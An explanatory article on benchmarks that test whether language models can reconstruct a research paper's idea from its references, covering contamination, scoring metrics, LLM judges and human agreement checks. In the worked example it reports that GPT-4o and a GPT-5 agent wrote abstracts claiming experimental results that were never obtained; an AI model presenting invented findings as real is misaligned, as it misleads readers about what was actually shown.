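# Testing whether language models can reconstruct the idea of a machine learning paper from its references

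## The task and its parts

Idea reconstruction is a test for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The testers pick a research paper that the model should not have seen, give the model some of the earlier work the paper builds on, and ask it to propose the idea for the next paper. Then they check how close the proposal is to the published paper's idea. The test has no settled name, and researchers have called it "insight anticipation", "contribution generation" and "reconstruction".

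The model reads a *reference set* of prior work, usually titles and abstracts, and has to reconstruct the idea of a *target paper* that it never sees during the test. The *target idea* is a short statement of that paper's contribution. In some tests it is the paper's own title and abstract, and in others it is a summary that a second language model wrote from the full text. Normally, a large language model (LLM) called the *LLM judge* compares the generated idea with the target idea and returns a score or a verdict.

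The test depends on the model not already knowing the answer. Testers therefore look for target papers that came out after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which nothing entered its training data. A conference's date is a poor guide because authors often post a free preprint months earlier. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set its threshold at October 3, 2023, the cutoff of a widely used version of GPT-4o. It collected papers from conferences held in 2024 and 2025, then excluded any that had appeared before that date on arXiv, the field's main preprint archive.

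*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the target paper or text that gives away its idea. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from prompt leakage, which occurs when the material the model reads during the test gives away the answer. Testers can prevent most prompt leakage by removing every reference as recent as the target paper, but this doesn't affect what the model memorised in training.

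### Why compare with a published paper

Researchers are interested in these tests because AI may come to do a large part of AI research. Research systems built on language models can already search the literature, run experiments and write up the results. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that good execution is worth little if the project was a poor choice, and that much less is known about how well these systems choose projects than about how well they carry them out. They call this skill research taste, and it includes choosing what to read, which problems to work on and which methods to use. If models could run experiments but not think of good ones, human researchers would still have to supply the ideas, and the speed at which they did so would limit progress.

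The obvious way to find out whether a model has good ideas is to ask experts. The best-known study to do this was led by Chenglei Si in 2024 and covered seven narrow topics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 104 researchers took part, each condition had 49 proposals, and the raters did not know which proposals came from a model. The model's ideas scored higher on novelty than the human ones. The study needed a lot of specialist labour, and Qiu and colleagues point out that the labour grows with every idea that somebody has to read.

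According to *ResearchCube* (2026), the NLP researchers in Si's study also agreed with one another in only 56.1% of pairwise comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A language model used as a rater reached 53.3%. Human ratings are not always this inconsistent (the same paper cites another study in which agreement between human scorers was 0.83), but low agreement matters when the ratings are used to evaluate other measures. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic measure of novelty on 93 ideas from Si's study and treated the experts' disagreement as a practical limit on how well the measure could perform.

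Even raters who agree perfectly might be rating the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark built on seven research competitions, in which ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with its performance. They add that the ratings may still have measured novelty accurately. Zhong and colleagues note that when Si's group later had people carry out the ideas, the initial advantage of the model's ideas narrowed. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) cite this gap between perceived novelty and research outcomes as one reason generated ideas are hard to evaluate, and propose unseen future papers as a possible solution.

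A published paper gives testers the same fixed target for every model, and testing another model takes only computation. Somebody also thought the idea worth months of work and got it published. But the test measures something narrower than the ability to propose good ideas. He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) concede in *GIANTS* that the target idea is "just one of many possible subsequent ideas", so a model can propose an excellent idea and still get a low mark because the published paper pursued a different one. Recovering a known idea is a different achievement from impressing a panel of experts, so neither score can substitute for the other.

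### Why machine learning

Machine learning suits these tests because its researchers post most of their work on arXiv, where anyone can download it. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasting research, contains about 98,000 target papers from two years of arXiv preprints in six AI-related categories, with links to the earlier work that each one cites. In a sample of 984 of these papers, the average bibliography had about 35 entries.

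The field has to produce new target papers quickly, because each new generation of models has a later knowledge cutoff. A paper published too late to be in the training data of last year's models may be in that of this year's. Wen and colleagues, testing models that were new in the autumn of 2026, could draw 87 prominent deep learning papers from the four months between May and early September. Zhong and colleagues found 5,188 papers on machine learning systems alone from the first eight months of the year. In a field where only a few dozen relevant papers appear each year, testers would have to use either old papers or a very small sample.

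The method can also be used outside machine learning. Chen and colleagues include papers from five Nature journals, including ones in astronomy and medicine, and the benchmark by He-Yueya and colleagues also covers economics and mathematics.

### A worked example

When given a passage and a question that the passage does not answer, language models often make up an answer instead of declining. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) addresses this familiar fault. Ajith and colleagues use this paper, which appeared on September 26, 2025, to illustrate their version of the task.

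The idea of the paper needs a little background. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and a direction is then an arrow in that space. Lavi and colleagues averaged the activations for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

*candidate direction = mean activation (unanswerable) − mean activation (answerable)*

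They did this separately for every layer and for several positions in the text, which produced many candidate directions. To choose one, they added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that most strongly pushed the model towards the reply "unanswerable". For a new question, they measure how far its activations point along the chosen direction and classify the question as unanswerable if the result is above a threshold. Adding the direction to the activations also makes the model abstain, and removing it makes the model answer even when the passage doesn't help.

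The reference set for this target paper had six entries:

- *SQuAD* (2016), a large collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles
- *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), whose authors had already trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to spot unanswerable questions
- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), the source of a set of test questions called SelfAware
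- *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), on the linear structure in how models represent true and false statements
- *CREPE* (2022), a set of questions that rest on false presuppositions
- *RepLiQA* (2024), a set of questions about specially written documents that are not on the web

Ajith and colleagues gave two models the titles and abstracts of these six papers, along with the names of the target paper's authors, and asked them to predict a follow-up paper and write its title and abstract. An LLM judge then scored each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 meant a related but clearly different earlier paper and 10 meant a paraphrase of the real abstract.

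GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of October 1, 2023, proposed a "unified framework" for question answering, which it coincidentally named PRESCIENCE. The framework uses language models to sort questions into those that are answerable, those that are unanswerable and those with a false presupposition, and then corrects the false presuppositions. The judge gave the proposal a score of 4.

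The other answer came from an agent built on the later GPT-5, with a cutoff of September 30, 2024. An agent is a model that can use tools over several steps, and this one could search the earlier literature as well as read the six abstracts. Its title was "Answerability Directions: Probing and Steering LLMs to Abstain in Context-Conditional Question Answering", and the judge gave it 9. Set against the elements of the real paper, the two answers look like this:

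| Element of the target idea | GPT-4o (4 of 10) | GPT-5 agent (9 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Models answer questions that the passage cannot settle | Partly there; the emphasis is on false presuppositions | There, along with false presuppositions |
| A linear direction in the activations encodes answerability | Missing, apart from a nod to research on how models represent truth | There |
| A linear readout of the activations flags unanswerable questions | Missing | There, as "linear probes" |
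| Pushing the activations along the direction makes the model abstain | Missing | There |
| The detector carries over to other datasets | Missing | There |
| The effect on abstention decides which candidate direction to keep | Missing | Missing |

GPT-4o's abstract was in the right research area but missed the paper's contribution. It reads like a combination of the references, with a use for each dataset. The agent identified what Lavi and colleagues had discovered and most of what they did with it.

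The score of 9 still looks a little high. The agent's abstract uses pushing on the activations only to show that the direction is real, whereas Lavi and colleagues also used it to choose the direction. The judge took off at most one point for this difference. A specialist might take off more, because the way of finding the direction is a good part of what was new, and the agent's linear probes are close to the classifier in one of the six references. The target idea was fairly close to the references in this case.

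The agent probably did not succeed by remembering the target paper. Its version of GPT-5 dates from August 7, 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, and its search tool hid the paper and everything published on the same day or later. But the gap between 4 and 9 does not measure the difference between the two models, because only one of them could search.

Both abstracts also report results from experiments that nobody ran. GPT-4o wrote that its framework improves accuracy on several datasets, and the agent wrote that its method reduces hallucination. They invented these findings because they had to write the abstract of a finished paper. A high score means that the idea resembles the published one, but it isn't evidence that the model could have made the idea work.

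### The designs

Instead of giving the model six well-chosen references, testers can describe the problem, provide a whole bibliography, or provide no references and measure how much help the model needs. Researchers can also use the comparison to train models, as in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026). The table lists the main designs. In it, *influential references* are the few cited papers that appear most central to a paper's contribution. *Parent papers* are two cited papers whose combination is said to have produced the target idea.

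| Design | What the model sees | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem description | The problem that the target paper tackled, without the method | The model proposes the authors' method |
| Influential references | Ajith and colleagues give the titles and abstracts of one to ten influential references | A high similarity score, from 1 to 10 |
| Inspiring papers and a topic | Qiu and colleagues give five papers that inspired the target paper, plus its topic | A high similarity score, from 0 to 5, for the best of several ideas; or an idea that leads the judge to pick the target paper out of four options |
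| Parent papers | He-Yueya and colleagues give summaries of two parent papers | A high similarity score, from 1 to 10 |
| Whole bibliography | Chen and colleagues give the titles and abstracts of all the earlier references they could retrieve and date, under anonymous labels | A yes from the judge; the *match rate* is the share of generated ideas that get one |
| Hints at a price | Wen and colleagues give no references; a second model that knows the target idea answers multiple-choice questions, and answers the first model thought unlikely cost more | The judge accepts the central object and mechanism; the *compression cost* is the number of bits of hints it took |
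| A field's later output | Zhong and colleagues give a searchable collection of a field's papers up to the end of 2025 | A large set of proposals resembles the field's 2026 papers, in the work cited and in the ideas |

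## How closeness to the published idea is scored

Nearly every test design must measure how close a generated idea is to the published one. The methods range in strictness from counting shared words to accepting an answer only if it contains the mechanism that defines the paper. The same answer can do well by one method and fail by another, so a benchmark's headline score is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring method.

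### Shared words

ROUGE-L is an old measure for automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the generated text, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the target.

Suppose the target idea is "A linear direction in the activations shows whether a question is answerable." The sentence "A larger dataset in the benchmark shows whether a model is accurate" is about something else, but seven of its twelve words (a, in, the, shows, whether, a, is) occur in the target in the same order, so its precision is 7/12, or 0.58. The sentence "Hidden states encode, along one axis, if some passage can settle what users ask" expresses nearly the same idea as the target but shares no words with it, so its precision is 0.

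Real abstracts are less extreme, but Ajith and colleagues found the same fault with them. They scored GPT-5's predictions alongside trivial answers. They used a random paper from the same arXiv category and a random influential reference as *floor baselines*, which show what a model could score without an idea of its own. They used a paraphrase of the real abstract as the *ceiling baseline*. The last column of the table gives the results from LACER, the team's LLM judge.

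| Text compared with the real abstract | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | LACER (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paper, same arXiv category | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| Random influential reference | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5's prediction | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 5.64 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 10.00 |

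GPT-5 scores lower on ROUGE-L precision than a random paper from the same category, although the judge rated its ideas more than four points higher. Its recall is slightly higher than the random paper's, as one would expect if GPT-5 just wrote longer abstracts. A small fine-tuned model had the highest precision, 0.20, but the judge gave it only 3.99. ROUGE-L can detect a paraphrase that keeps many of the original words, but lower scores mostly reflect how people in the field write abstracts.

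### Related words

BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its context, and words with similar uses get similar lists. For each word of the generated text, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the target, then averages:

*precision = (1 / number of generated words) × Σ (similarity to the closest target word)*

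Recall works the same way but starts from the target's words. "Axis" can now earn some credit for "direction", and "hidden states" for "activations".

BERTScore gives credit for related words, so it can score two sentences as close even when their claims conflict. "Adding the direction makes the model abstain" and "Adding the direction makes the model answer" make opposite claims but differ in only one word, so nearly every word has a perfect match. In the table above, GPT-5's BERTScore precision only ties with the random paper's. Its recall is higher than the random paper's, but not far above that of a copied reference.

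*IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2024), one of the early benchmarks that go from references to ideas, uses BERTScore. Its targets are 2,374 biomedical papers published in 2024, with reference sets drawn from 29,408 cited papers. It includes only references that have at least five citations, report original research and appear in the target's background section. The model receives the abstracts, with instructions to act as a biomedical researcher and not to copy ideas directly.

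Later results on this benchmark show that BERTScore can rank systems very differently from a rating of content. *FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five idea-generating systems on it and also had a language model rate how much each idea overlapped with the target. The system with the lowest BERTScore (0.482) had the second-highest overlap rating, 7.24 out of 10. The system with the lowest overlap rating, 5.03, was in the middle on BERTScore. All five BERTScores lay between 0.48 and 0.56, a narrow range for telling the systems apart and well below a practical ceiling of 0.718.

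### Graded ratings by a language model

An LLM judge can recognise that "axis" means "direction" in context, or that two similar sentences contradict each other. IdeaBench's overlap rating comes from this kind of judge. *AgentPanel* (2026) describes the rating as measuring how much the substance of the two ideas overlaps, beyond any similarity in meaning between the texts.

The difficulty is deciding what a 4 or a 7 means. He-Yueya and colleagues give their judge a written rubric, on which a score of just under 5 means that the idea is on the right topic but misses the core contribution or the technical detail. Ajith and colleagues teach their judge by example. LACER stands for "Lattice of Automatically Constructed Exemplars for Reference", and they built its scale as follows:

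1. They take a real target paper and order its influential references by how many short word sequences each shares with the target's abstract. The reference in the middle becomes the example of a 1.
2. A language model paraphrases the target's abstract, and the paraphrase becomes the example of a 10.
3. GPT-5 invents eight papers that lead from one to the other, changing one aspect at a time, such as the task, the technique or the type of contribution. These become the examples for 2 to 9.
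4. Five such ladders go into the judge's instructions.
5. The judge reads a new pair of abstracts and picks the score whose examples fit best.

One ladder begins with PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, and ends with a system that recognises people's clothing and accessories in street-camera footage from Indian cities. Rung 3 is a toolkit for recognising clothing and accessories, rung 5 is a city-wide system that does so in real time, and rung 7 is a version adapted to Indian dress. Another ladder begins with a collection of competition mathematics problems and ends with Ada-Instruct, a method that fine-tunes a model on ten examples to write long, complex instructions for training other models. Rung 5 is a collection of problems from several subjects, and rung 6 is a study showing that existing methods can't produce long instructions. A model fine-tuned to write instructions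 appears only at rung 8.

This avoids the need for human-written examples and gives the scale fixed ends, but the steps between them are uneven. The example that scores 5 on the surveillance ladder is almost the same as the target paper with India left out, while the one that scores 5 on the Ada-Instruct ladder doesn't contain the method at all.

Scores at the bottom of the scale are also higher than intended. An influential reference should get about 1, but a random one gets 4.31 on average, perhaps because the examples of a 1 are too remote. PyTorch, for instance, is a tool that the surveillance system might use, while many influential references are much more closely related to the paper that cites them. At that average, a model could get roughly a 4 by copying out one of the papers it was given. GPT-4o's answer about unanswerable questions got a 4, so it scored no better than a copied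 reference would.

### Ranking the real idea among generated ones

Guo and colleagues wanted to credit a good idea even when it differs from the published one. They gave GPT-4o the real idea together with *n* generated ones, without revealing which was which, and asked it to order them by a chosen quality such as novelty or feasibility. The Insight Score is then

*I = (1/m) × Σ (rᵢ − 1) / n*

where *m* is the number of target papers and *rᵢ* is the rank of the real idea for paper *i*. If there are three generated ideas and the real one comes second of four, the paper contributes (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A score of 0 means that the real idea always came first, and 1 means that it always came last. A ranker that guessed at random would produce about 0.5.

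This number doesn't measure closeness, because an idea unrelated to the target can outrank it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, with GPT-5-mini as the ranker, the five systems scored between 0.72 and 0.93 for novelty and between 0.07 and 0.14 for feasibility. The ranker usually rated the generated ideas as newer than the published ones and much harder to carry out.

The score also depends on how well the ranker can judge quality, and GPT-4o was probably a weak choice. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to pick the better paper in each of 269 pairs of conference papers on similar subjects. GPT-4o picked the paper with the higher overall rating from reviewers 54.9% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5. GPT-4o did better on soundness, at 74.7%. A smaller worry is that the ranking prompt printed in *IdeaBench* always lists the real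 idea first. Language models can favour an item because of its position, so Chen and colleagues run each comparison in both orders when they have models choose between two ideas.

### Slot by slot

A single grade doesn't show which part of the idea the model got right. Zhong and colleagues have a language model summarise each abstract under five headings (contribution type, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan), and a judge then decides for each heading whether the two summaries agree. Most pairs of papers share a contribution type and few share a research plan, so the rarer agreements count for more:

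*weight of a slot = −log₂ p*

Here *p* is the fraction of human papers that agree on the slot with at least one of their five nearest neighbours among the other human papers.

In a made-up example where *p* is 1/2 for contribution type, 1/4 each for problem and motivation, 1/16 for approach and 1/32 for research plan, the weights are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, which add up to 14. A generous judge might say that GPT-4o's answer about unanswerable questions agrees with the real paper on the first three slots. A plain count would give it 3/5, or 0.60, but the weighted score is 5/14, or 0.36. The lower score seems fairer for an answer that has the right problem but not the method. When Zhong and colleagues score a whole set of proposals, though, different proposals can match different slots of the same paper, so the set can score high even if no single proposal has the complete idea.

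Before settling on LACER, Ajith and colleagues tried a similar method called FacetScore, which graded the purpose, mechanism, evaluation and contribution type separately on five-point scales and averaged the grades. They dropped it because LACER agreed significantly better with human rankings. FacetScore may have done worse partly because a plain average gives a shared contribution type as much weight as a shared mechanism.

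### A yes or a no

Chen and colleagues give no partial credit. Their judge reads the target paper's title and abstract alongside one generated idea, and decides whether both describe the same core research idea. To match, they must share the same problem and essentially the same mechanism or claim, though the wording can differ. A generated idea does not match if it shares only the field or keywords, restates the bibliography in generic terms, or takes a different approach to the same problem.

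In one example of a match, the target paper is *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). It separates what a model has memorised about its training data from the general patterns it has learned, and estimates that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Kimi K3, a Chinese model, proposed training on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn, and measuring how many bits the model stores. Every judge accepted this as a match, although it lacks the 3.6-bit estimate and the target's further results on how memorisation changes with the amount of data. The target had been on arXiv for about ten months before Kimi K3's estimated knowledge cutoff, so it may have been in the model's training data.

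Their example of a miss comes from physics. The target idea was to track how a magnon condensate, in which magnetic waves in a solid settle into one shared state, first acquires a definite phase. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed letting two such condensates overlap and looking for interference. The proposal had the right subject and the right kind of material but addressed a different question, and every judge rejected it. A judge using a graded scale would probably have given it a middling score.

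### Checks against human readers

A judge can apply a sensible rubric badly, so testers compare its scores with people's. Ajith and colleagues did this for LACER with ten target papers. For each paper, five annotators ranked ten candidate abstracts by how close they came to the paper's real abstract. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of candidate pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

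Against 250 expert rankings, tau was 0.27 for ROUGE-L, 0.40 for BERTScore and 0.35 for ASPIRE, a measure designed for comparing scientific papers. One of LACER's tau and the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.57 and the other 0.53. The source's wording leaves unclear which is which, but the gap is small enough that it hardly matters. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55, midway between the two, means that two rankings agree on about 78 of every 100 pairs, compared with about 64 for ROUGE-L's 0.27.

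On this material, LACER agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The annotators had helped create the benchmark, though they had tried out different versions of the metric on ten other papers. The candidates were real references and ideas from four older models, including GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B. The study doesn't test whether LACER can separate the best models of 2026, which is harder than telling a copied reference from a good reconstruction.

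He-Yueya and colleagues had two doctoral students in computer science rate 60 generated ideas on the same scale as their judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.761 with the average of the two students' ratings. Spearman's measure, which correlates ranks, usually comes out higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.76 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.57, so this judge is not clearly better than LACER. With only 60 ideas, the true Spearman correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.85. Averaging the students' ratings also removes some of their individual noise, which makes the correlation higher than it would be with either student alone.

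Zhong and colleagues also checked their slot judge against human annotators. Chen and colleagues report no human check of their yes/no judge but list one among their next steps. Such a check matters more for their match rates than for most scores, because some of their judges are more permissive than others and a yes/no verdict can't record a near miss. If people would set a different threshold for a match, every match rate would change.

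### What can distort a score

Length is the most obvious factor that could distort the score. Wang and colleagues assumed that language models tend to prefer ideas with more detail, so they designed LigBench to rewrite every idea into the same four-part form before judging it. LigBench judges quality, but length could also affect closeness scores because a longer text has more chances to mention something that the target contains. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the ideas that single models proposed averaged 56 words. Ideas from a pipeline in which several models review and select ideas averaged 114 words, closer to the target average of 191. The pipeline also had a much higher match rate, and Chen and colleagues accept that length could explain part of the gain.

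Wording can influence even a judge that is comparing ideas. He-Yueya and colleagues used one Gemini model to extract the target ideas and another, Gemini 3 Pro, to rewrite them and act as the main judge. The judge might therefore rate an answer in Gemini's usual style as closer to the target than it is. As a reasonable precaution, they repeated the evaluation with Qwen3-14B, a judge from a different model family.

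A judge may also favour its own family of models. When Ajith and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5 scored 5.66 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.04. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5's lead shrank from 0.62 to 0.10. Favouritism may explain some of this change, but much of it must come from the Opus judge giving all the models similar scores. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, also shrank under the Opus judge, from 0.92 to 0.12.

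Across the eight models, the two judges' average scores have a correlation of about 0.76. The team is reassured by a higher figure, 0.97, but that one also includes the paraphrase and the copied reference, which any competent judge would score at opposite ends of the scale. The judges broadly agree on which models are better, but a lead of half a point may depend as much on the judge as on the model.

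Deciding how general an idea can be and still count as a match is harder. "Use a model's activations to detect unanswerable questions" describes the paper by Lavi and colleagues, but it also describes the earlier work they built on. Chen and colleagues tell their judge to reject anything "overly generic" but give no rule for deciding what qualifies.

Being too specific seems to lower an answer's score less. For the paper on memorisation, the pipeline proposed storing random records under keys and separately measuring how many bits a model holds, how many it can retrieve with the key and how many an outsider can extract. The target paper's abstract doesn't mention this three-way split, but the judges unanimously called the proposal a match. A long answer can therefore include several specific guesses and get credit for the right one, unless the judge has instructions to penalise the wrong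 ones.

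## Tests that describe the problem and hide the method

Some reconstruction tests give the model the target paper's description of its problem, and the model has to propose the method. The model doesn't have to find a gap in the literature or decide which gap matters, because the authors have already done both. The test therefore measures only whether the model can find a method for a stated problem. The main difficulty is that authors already have their solution in mind when they describe the problem, so the description tends to hint at the solution.

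### Splitting an abstract in two

*SCIMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) built an early version of this test from 67,408 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research. The model was given the sentences of each abstract that a classifier had labelled as background, and had to write a sentence from the rest of the abstract, which contained the idea. Papers from before 2021 were used for training, those from 2021 for development and those from 2022 for testing.

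Many ideas could follow from the same background, so the team added a *seed term*, a phrase that the idea had to be about. They used software to find statements in the hidden sentence that one thing is used for another, such as a method for a task. One of the two things became the seed term and the other stayed hidden. For *ELLE* (2022), a paper on updating language models as new data arrives, the seed term was "knowledge acquisition". The hidden term was "function preserved model expansion", which means enlarging a model without changing what it computes.

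This process produced 5,309 test items of uneven quality. In a manual check, the software that found the "used for" relations was right only 65% of the time. To get a cleaner and harder set, Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each background and its answer, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. They kept the tenth of items with the lowest similarity, at most 0.074. They then manually removed items whose background was irrelevant, used unexplained terms or still gave away the answer, which left 194. Selecting for low similarity makes copying less useful, but it may also favour answers that nobody could infer from the background.

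The model could also receive three kinds of "inspiration":

- **Semantic neighbours** are the hidden terms from up to 20 training items with similar backgrounds and seed terms.
- **Knowledge-graph neighbours** are terms linked to the seed term in a network of methods and tasks from the training papers.
- **Citation neighbours** are up to five titles that the target paper itself cites, all from before 2021.

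Citation neighbours are a small reference set that can reveal a lot about the target idea. One target paper, *MELM* (2022), masks the names in a text and has a language model fill the gaps, to create extra training examples for software that finds names. The cited titles included *An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition* and *Contextual Augmentation*, whose subtitle mentions augmenting data with related words. Together, these titles come fairly close to the target idea. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using citations assumes more help, since a researcher would have to supply the relevant papers.

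The table compares four of the systems. The team fine-tuned T5, a small, older model, on the training papers, and gave GPT-4 only a few examples in its instructions. The automatic scores cover all 194 items, and six NLP experts rated ideas for 50 of them.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Ideas rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.151 | 0.624 | 73% |
| GPT-4 with knowledge-graph neighbours | 0.152 | 0.626 | 66% |
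| T5 | 0.246 | 0.685 | 22% |
| T5 with semantic neighbours and training against copying | 0.258 | 0.686 | 48% |

T5 got higher automatic scores, but the experts preferred GPT-4. T5 had learned the stock phrases of NLP abstracts, which raised its word overlap with the real sentence. GPT-4 wrote much longer answers, which lowered its overlap and may also have impressed the experts. Adding inspirations hardly changed GPT-4's automatic scores. With the older GPT-3.5, adding cited titles cut the share of helpful ideas from 33% to 16%.

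Neither kind of score measures how often a system found the published idea. The experts judged whether a suggestion was relevant, clear, sensible and different from the background, not whether it matched the paper. They also often disagreed, with pairs of experts giving the same label between 44% and 75% of the time on ten shared items.

A second study compared GPT-4's ideas with the real ones on technical detail and innovation. The real idea was significantly better in 85% of comparisons. In the other 15%, the real idea was ambiguous or lacked context, so those cases weren't wins for GPT-4. Models often suggested generic steps such as "data augmentation and transfer learning", or just proposed the opposite of the stated problem, such as "low latency" when the background described "high latency".

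The team tried to improve the ideas by showing GPT-4 similar earlier work and telling it to propose something different. Experts found 56% of the revised ideas more novel, but the revisions often just added components. For a paper on translating live speech, GPT-4 first suggested predicting pauses to find the boundaries between speech units. Two rounds later, it proposed "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", which added attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. The paper's actual method gathers acoustic information step by step until it detects a boundary, and the revised proposal is no closer to this than the first.

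### What the seed term gives away

The instructions for the experts include an example that shows how much a seed term can help. The background is about turning ordinary questions into database queries, and the stated problem is that an existing graph-based encoder (the part of the system that reads the question) doesn't model the question's syntax well. The seed term is "diverse relational edge embedding". One of the answers marked as helpful is a graph-based encoder that uses a diverse relational edge embedding to model the question's syntax. This answer joins the seed term to the stated problem and adds almost nothing, so a model could write it without knowing what such an embedding is.

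In about half of the full test set (2,623 of 5,309 items), the seed term is something used and the model must supply its purpose. For example, the item for *MELM* gives the seed term "data augmentation" and hides the task, but the background already mentions named-entity recognition. Only the other half gives the purpose and hides the means, as one would expect from a test of finding methods.

Wang and colleagues justify the seed term as a stand-in for guidance from a human user, and accept that the task would be harder without it. *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) similarly gives a model a problem and one part of an idea, and asks it to name the other part. In one example, the problem is that video generators struggle with complex narratives, and the missing part is the source of inspiration, storyboarding. A language model extracted the problem descriptions from abstracts. The same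 model later flagged about 22% of the items for leaking the answer, and the team discarded them.

### Cutting the method out of a paper

*FrontierScience Bench* (Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives the model no seed term but far more text. The team collected 88 machine learning papers published in 2024, excluding any that were longer than 15 pages or heavily mathematical. They then removed every description of the method they could find from each paper's abstract, introduction and related work. The model reads the remaining text, writes an outline and expands it into a full methods section. OpenAI's similarly named FrontierScience, introduced in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), is a separate benchmark of physics, chemistry and biology.

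The redaction took two passes by hand. The authors divided up the papers and deleted revealing passages, and then one of them reviewed the whole set. They had tried to automate the work with GPT-4o in three ways:

1. They asked it to redact the whole text. In their example, it returned the paper essentially unchanged.
2. They asked about one sentence at a time. GPT-4o missed sentences that depended on their context, and when it also saw the neighbouring sentences it often deleted necessary background.
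3. They had it split the text by topic, then deleted any part that contained a phrase such as "we propose" or a name the authors had coined. In a paper on grading school science, GPT-4o listed "formative assessments" as a coined name, so large parts of the background disappeared.

Without automation, somebody has to redact each new set of papers by hand.

The four models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A jury of language models scored each predicted method from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one. Each judge scored a prediction five times, and the final score was the average of the judges' most frequent scores. No model judged its own predictions. All four models averaged between 3 and 3.5, where a 3 means the method has some similarities but misses key details. The small differences between the models are hard to interpret, partly because the jury was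 slightly different for each one.

One typical prediction concerned semantic caches, which save computation by reusing a stored answer when a new question means the same as an old one. The target paper's method generates questions for testing such caches. A language model extracts facts from documents, writes questions that those facts answer, discards the questions that fail to retrieve the right document, and rephrases the rest. o3-mini proposed a different mechanism for the same goal, a generative adversarial network in which one network produces questions while another learns to reject bad ones. The jury gave this proposal 3.33.

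In all three examples of very low scores, the target paper measured something and the model proposed building something. One paper tested what language models fail to understand because they have no senses, and the prediction was a new model with vision, hearing and touch. Another compared the summaries that people write from speech and from transcripts, and the prediction was a system that writes summaries. The third measured how consistently models answer repeated questions, and the prediction was a framework for making them more consistent. Three papers can't show how common this is, but some low scores may reflect a wrong guess about the kind of paper, which a problem description doesn't always make clear.

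Li and colleagues checked their jury against one human evaluator on ten predictions. They report the mean absolute error (the average gap between the two scores) as 0.725 in the text and 0.625 in a table. The ten gaps add up to 6.25, so the table is right. The evaluator gave five predictions a 4 and five an 8. The average gap was 0.25 for the 8s but 1.00 for the 4s, where the jury's scores ran from 3.25 to 5.50. The check is therefore least reassuring for low scores, which matter most because the models' averages were all below 4. It also includes no prediction that the evaluator scored below 4.

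### Hints that survive

Li and colleagues concede that subtle hints about the method may remain even after two passes. Introductions and related-work sections are full of such hints, because authors tend to mention the earlier failures that their own method fixes. For a paper on optimising program performance, GPT-4o proposed converting the code into graphs with ProGraML, which the paper also used. The idea could have come from a leftover hint or from GPT-4o's knowledge of the field, and there is no way to tell which from the jury's score.

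Other teams have automated the search for leaks. *AAAR-1.0* (2024), which asks models to design a paper's experiments, deletes the experiment sections and has a language model compare the remaining sentences with a list of the experiments. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a filter that discards a paper's context if any sentence has an embedding similarity above 0.82 with the hypothesis the model is supposed to generate. That threshold caught 95% of paraphrases in a trial. But the filter is designed to detect restatements, and an introduction can make a method obvious without restating it.

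### Other methods that might work

Even when the model is given the problem, a low score may mean it found a different solution. Li and colleagues concede that a predicted method could work as well as the original or better. They didn't run any of the predicted methods, so they can't say how often this happened.

Sternlicht and Hope provide some indirect evidence. Their best systems ranked the real answer among the top three possible answers only about 10% of the time. Yet five researchers who compared suggestions for 100 examples ranked the system's top choice about as helpful as the real answer. But they were judging whether a suggestion inspired interesting ideas, which is a lower standard than whether it would work.

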